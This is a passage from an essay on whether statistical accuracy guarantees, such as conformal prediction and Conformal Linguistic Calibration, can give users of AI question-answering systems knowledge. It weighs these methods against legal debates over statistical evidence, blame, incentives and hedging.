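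An answer with good grounds may still not give the user knowledge if the system also gives answers with poor grounds. Suppose that, of 1,000 answers, the system copies 900 from records and gets 9 of them wrong. It guesses the other 100 and gets 41 of those wrong. The overall error rate is 5 percent. The user receives a copied answer but cannot tell it from a guess.

Vandenburgh discusses a similar case, which Alvin Goldman made famous in 1976. A man drives through an area full of barn façades that look just like real barns from the road. He happens to look at one of the few real barns and believes that it is a barn. He can see it clearly, but many philosophers deny that he knows it is a barn, because he could easily have been looking at a façade. The user is better off than the driver, because most of the answers around hers have good grounds. But one answer in ten is a guess, and she can't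 tell from the guarantee whether hers is one.

The developers could solve this problem without lowering the error rate. If the system marked each copied date and linked to the record, the user could tell it from a guess and read the record herself. Her grounds would then be much like Ben's, and she would no longer need to rely on the guaranteed error rate.

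## What a guarantee lets a speaker say, and whether more should be required

Suppose the system gives no link to a record, so the user has only its output and the 5 percent bound. A friend asks her when the bridge opened. She could reply in several ways, and the system could give any of the same replies.

| Sentence | Does the guarantee let her know it? |
|---|---|
| "It opened in 1932" | Not by itself |
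| "It opened in 1931 or 1932" | Not by itself |
| "It probably opened in 1932" | Only if the average is a good guide to this question |
| "This method errs on at most 5 percent of such questions" | Yes, if she knows that the assumptions hold |

The sentence about the method is the safest, but it takes some care to get right. "Such questions" must refer to the group that the bound covers, which may be all questions or only those the system answers. A split conformal guarantee also averages over the calibration sets that the developers might have drawn, so the error rate with their actual set could be slightly above 5 percent. Finally, the speaker has to know that new questions are exchangeable with the calibration questions. Developers know this if they drew both at random from one pool. A user usually has to take the developers' word for it, which is an ordinary way to learn something.

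Claims about error rates can be wrong by bad luck. Suppose the developers decide in advance to announce "at most 1 percent of its answers are wrong" only if the system gets 300 calibration answers right in a row, which would happen less than 5 percent of the time if the true error rate were above 1 percent. Their evidence is more like Ben's newspaper than like Anna's lottery odds, even though it also leaves a small chance of error. If their claim were false, the system would most probably have made a mistake in the test, and they wouldn't have announced anything.

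The bound doesn't always justify saying "probably." Anna can say that her ticket almost certainly lost because she knows the odds for that ticket, but the user knows only the system's average accuracy. If the system answers 95 percent of all questions correctly but only 20 percent of rare ones, and the bridge is obscure, 1932 may well be the wrong year. The user can still say that she would bet on 1932, since that only describes her own confidence. A system's hedges are harder to interpret. Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025) point out in *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* that "I think there is an 80 percent chance" may mean only that the model is 80 percent sure, whatever its actual success rate.

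### Why a longer list doesn't help

A list of years is more likely to include the right one than a single year is to be right, but that higher probability doesn't seem to be enough for knowledge. Anna's belief that her ticket lost already amounts to a very long list, since it means that the winner is one of the other 9,999,999 tickets. Her list is as long as it can be without including every ticket, and she still doesn't seem to know that hers lost.

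The same is true of conformal prediction. With 999 calibration questions, moving the threshold from the 950th score to the 999th cuts misses from 5 percent to 0.1 percent and makes the lists longer. The speaker still expects the right year to be on the list because most of the 1,000 equally likely ranks are within the threshold. If she has no other reason, the claim that the year is on the list is a lottery proposition, however long the list is. The exception is a list of every possible year, but she wouldn't need a guarantee to know that the bridge opened in one of them.

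A hearer who treats such a list as known can also draw bad conclusions from it. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that the bridge opened in 1931, a 5 percent chance that it opened in 1932 and a 5 percent chance that it opened later. The system outputs "1931 or 1932", which is 95 percent likely to be right. The user then finds a photograph, taken on the last day of 1931, that shows the bridge unfinished. If she knew that the bridge opened in one of those two years, she could now conclude that it opened in 1932, but the chance of that is only one half.

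Sometimes people do know a vague claim without knowing a precise one. Someone who finds a worn plaque on a bridge, with only "193" legible in the opening date, knows that the bridge opened in the 1930s because the plaque would have looked different if it had opened in the 1920s. Vagueness helps her because her evidence distinguishes between decades but not years. A coverage guarantee needn't come with any evidence of that kind.

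### Conformal Linguistic Calibration

Jiang and colleagues designed a method that makes a system's claims vaguer when it is uncertain. They treat a claim as ruling out possible worlds. "The bridge opened in 1932" rules out all the worlds in which it opened in some other year, and "it opened in the 1930s" rules out fewer. A system that abstains rules out none, so abstention is the limiting case of a vague answer. The method works as follows:

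1. A model answers the same question 100 times.
2. A language model groups the answers by meaning, and the system counts how many fall into each group.
3. Starting with the most common answer, the system adds the groups closest to it in meaning until the collection covers a chosen share of the 100 answers.
4. A language model writes a claim that fits the answers in the collection but not the others.

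In the third step, the system adds answers by closeness rather than frequency because the collection has to be easy to describe. If the most common answer to "When did Brexit happen?" is 2020, the system adds 2019 before 2016, even if 2016 came up more often. The developers then use Learn then Test to choose the share of answers that a claim must cover. Like the back-off method that deletes claims, this controls the error rate over many questions.

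Jiang and colleagues tested the method on SimpleQA, short factual questions chosen to be hard for GPT-4. They used a small model, Llama3-8B, and calibrated on half of the questions. On the other half, accuracy generally rose as the claims covered more of the sampled answers, and it stayed within the guaranteed range. For example, the most common answer to where Pepi Litman was born was Kyiv, which was wrong. A vaguer version placed the birth in "a major cultural and historical center" in central or eastern Ukraine, and a still vaguer one dropped "central or eastern".

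They report that the small model became more accurate than GPT-4o, which had answered 38.2 percent of SimpleQA correctly. The comparison favours the small model because the grading instructions allow any true generalisation, so "Something" counts as correct when the right answer is "Lion". The tolerated error rates they list for this test run from 55 to 95 percent, so even a claim that meets the strictest limit could be more likely wrong than right.

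Vaguer answers were also more accurate on 4,289 search queries from Natural Questions, where the model did better to begin with. Simply asking the model to be less specific worked badly, because it tended to replace names with "someone" or "something" regardless of the confidence level it was supposed to reach.

They also trained a model to rewrite single claims from biographies. At every confidence level they show, it left the founding date of the United States unchanged. It sensibly weakened "Miguel Díaz was born on May 8, 1994" to say only that he was born in 1994. At a higher confidence level, it wrote that he was born on a day that isn't a common birthdate, which is hardly worth telling anyone and isn't obviously safer. The researchers measure a claim's vagueness by the share of sampled answers it covers, and that share can differ a lot from how much information a reader loses.

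They prefer vague claims to hedged ones partly because other software can use them more easily. For a speaker who accepts the knowledge norm, this preference looks mistaken. "It opened in the early 1930s" has no hedge, so a listener will naturally take the speaker to know roughly when the bridge opened and to be unsure only of the year. If the speaker has only a success rate, she doesn't know the rough date either. "Probably 1932" would have warned the listener of this, but the vaguer statement doesn't.

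### Paying for knowledge with errors

All this assumes that it matters whether a speaker knows. If two answers are equally likely to be wrong, it is fair to ask why anyone should prefer the one that amounts to knowledge.

Enoch and colleagues argue that a court that ignores accurate statistics because they can't provide knowledge will make more mistakes, and somebody will suffer from them. They call this attitude "knowledge fetishism". Even if knowledge has some legal value, they would let it decide only between equally accurate options. They also ask why the law should care whether a person could properly assert a verdict.

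The argument works well for choosing a system to rely on. Suppose one medical system copies its answers from records and gets 50 in 1,000 wrong, while another uses patterns that nobody can trace and gets 20 wrong. A nurse who must act at once should use the second system, other things being equal, even if only the first could give her knowledge. But when she passes the answer on to a colleague, she can say "probably" or mention the error rate. Doing so wouldn't make the answer less accurate, so she can respect the knowledge norm without the loss of accuracy it causes in court.

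Krauss (2020), in *Against the Alleged Insufficiency of Statistical Evidence*, argues that statistics alone should sometimes be enough for a verdict. Krauss starts from the presumption that all relevant evidence should be given due weight. Philosophers who say statistics can't provide knowledge may be right, but they also need to show that a verdict requires knowledge. Krauss quotes model instructions from several American federal courts, which tell civil jurors to decide whether a claim is more likely true than not and don't require them to know that it is true.

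Refusing statistics would also leave many injured people without a remedy. Someone who becomes ill after exposure to a toxic chemical can often show only that the illness is more common among people who were exposed. When patients couldn't tell which company had made the drug that harmed them, courts have made each manufacturer pay in proportion to its share of the market. The Supreme Court let workers at a meat-processing plant use average times to show how long they had spent putting on protective clothing without pay.

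Krauss suggests that proportional payment could solve the gatecrasher problem too. If tickets cost a dollar, the organisers could collect about 50 cents from each of the 1,000 spectators. They would receive roughly the $501 they are owed, instead of the $1,000 they would get by winning every case in full. The 499 people who bought tickets would have to pay something, which seems unfair. But the proposal amounts to a hedged verdict, so it weakens Ross's claim in *Rehabilitating Statistical Evidence* (2021) that courts can never hedge. Ross is right that courts have tasks that individual thinkers don't, but some of those tasks allow for compromise.

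Krauss's strongest point is about people who would get nothing if courts excluded the statistics. It doesn't transfer easily to assertion, because a speaker who declines to say flatly that the bridge opened in 1932 can still give her friend the date and the error rate, so she withholds no evidence. Krauss's objection would apply, however, to a rule that made systems abstain whenever they lacked knowledge.

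### Who has a reason to take care

Enoch and colleagues use incentives to explain the law's suspicion of statistical evidence, an idea they take from the legal scholar Chris Sanchirico, who applied it to character evidence. When someone is deciding whether to commit a crime, his past record is already fixed, so the more a court relies on that record, the less his punishment depends on what he decides now. Similarly, John's decision outside the stadium hardly changes the proportion of gatecrashers, so a court that relies on that proportion weakens his incentive to buy a ticket. *Does Legal Epistemology Rest on a Mistake?* later repeats that this explanation, rather than the one about knowledge, supports their conclusions about the law.

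Market-share verdicts could also weaken a bus driver's reasons to take care, depending on which company employs him. Suppose that in 100 accidents a year nobody can identify the bus, and that Blue Bus Company drivers cause 70 of them. A court that goes by market share makes the company pay for all 100. The red-bus company pays nothing, so these lawsuits give it no reason to train its drivers better. But the Blue Bus Company still saves money whenever one of its drivers avoids an accident, because there is then no lawsuit. John can't prevent the lawsuit against him, since the crowd will gatecrash whatever he does. Enoch and colleagues accept that incentives differ between kinds of wrongdoing, and they leave the bus company's case open.

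The argument applies to answers about people, but not directly to a bridge's opening date, because a bridge has no incentives. If a bank refuses loans because of the default rate in an applicant's neighbourhood, paying her own bills on time won't help her get one. Jorgensen (2021), in *Algorithms and the Individual in Criminal Law*, argues for a related requirement in criminal justice, that people must be able to anticipate which features will count against them and to avoid those features by choice.

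If a regulator allows 50 wrong answers per 1,000 and a system gives 30, the limit alone gives its developers no reason to correct any of the 30. They could even remove a check that had been catching another 20 and still comply. A charge for every wrong answer would give them a reason to correct each one, without requiring anyone to decide which answers were knowledge.

### Blame, loans and eye examinations

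Enoch and colleagues allow that knowledge might matter indirectly, for instance if a guilty verdict expresses blame and blame requires knowledge. The philosopher Lara Buchak defends such a view. In her example, a phone disappears from a room where only Jake and Barbara had stayed behind, and men are ten times as likely as women to steal phones. She holds that it would be wrong to blame Jake on this evidence. It would also be wrong to blame him slightly less than a proven thief, because how much blame someone deserves depends on what he did, not on how likely he is to have done it. Krauss replies that trials, especially civil ones, may not assign blame in this sense, and that some theories of accident law leave out moral blame.

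An argument against letting algorithms allocate resources extends Buchak's point. Suppose a bank should lend to an applicant if she will repay. She then deserves the loan because she will repay it, so the bank must be justified in believing that she will. A score based on how often similar applicants repaid doesn't justify that belief, just as the odds don't justify Anna's. The bank therefore shouldn't allocate loans on the score alone.

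The obvious objection is that a more accurate algorithm would give more loans to people who deserve them. The reply is that accuracy isn't the only thing that makes a decision legitimate. A decision about what somebody deserves should rest on a judgment about her, and a bank that follows the score is only betting on what she is like. But on this argument, greater accuracy or efficiency can outweigh that consideration. One example is a place with too few eye specialists, where software screens diabetic patients' retinas for a disease that can cause blindness. Refusing to use the software would be hard to justify to patients who would otherwise go unscreened.

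The eye example also makes the category of purely statistical evidence look too broad. The software examines the patient's own retina, and its score would probably have been different if he had been ill, whereas the odds in a lottery are the same whether or not a ticket wins. A better objection is to the software's decision threshold, which maximises accuracy and so sends home a patient with a 20 percent chance of having the disease. That treats a missed case as no worse than an unnecessary examination, although a missed case could blind him and an unnecessary examination might only take up an afternoon.

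The argument's distinction between settling a question and betting on it also applies to answers about bridges. Most of the rest doesn't, because it depends on what someone deserves, and a wrong date for a bridge doesn't deny anyone what they deserve.

### When a flat answer ends the search

Someone who hears "it opened in 1932" will usually stop looking. Suppose the system gives 1,000 people unhedged answers, 50 of which are wrong. If everyone believes what they are told, there will be 50 false beliefs. If the system hedges instead, and this leads 400 people to check a reliable record, about 20 of them will discover a mistake and about 30 false beliefs will remain, assuming errors are as common among their answers as among the others. The hedge reduces the number of false beliefs without changing the error rate of the answers. Enoch and colleagues could accept this reason for hedging, because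 it concerns accuracy.

The risk of error also grows when a writer combines flat answers. If an article contains 20 of them, each with an independent 5 percent chance of being wrong, the chance that all 20 are right is $0.95^{20}$, or about 36 percent. A reader who sees only flat statements can't work this out. Ben's scores create a similar problem over the years, though much more slowly.

Jorgensen's idea of *resilience* is another way to describe what the bare guarantee lacks. Before deliberately harming someone, we need confidence that is high and also resilient, meaning that it would stay above the required level given most further evidence we might get. Statistics alone don't provide this. Jorgensen is writing about arrests and prison sentences, which are usually more serious than a wrong date, but the idea fits the AI user well. If she learns that her question is of a rare kind, her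 confidence should fall from 95 percent to 20. If the system had shown her the official record, learning this would hardly change her confidence.

Resilience doesn't explain everything. Anna would stay confident after learning almost anything short of the result, while Ben would lose his confidence if the paper printed a correction. It is still reasonable to ask for resilience before a system states a medical dose without a hedge, because the patient may act on the dose before anybody checks it.

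If a system attaches "probably" to every answer, including those it copied from good records, users will learn to ignore the word. Sometimes there is also no room for a hedge. A form may have a single box for the year a bridge opened, and leaving it empty may cause more trouble than a 5 percent chance of error. In that case Krauss's reasoning applies, and the system should fill in the most probable year. The next person to read the form will see only "1932", so it would help to record where the date came from.
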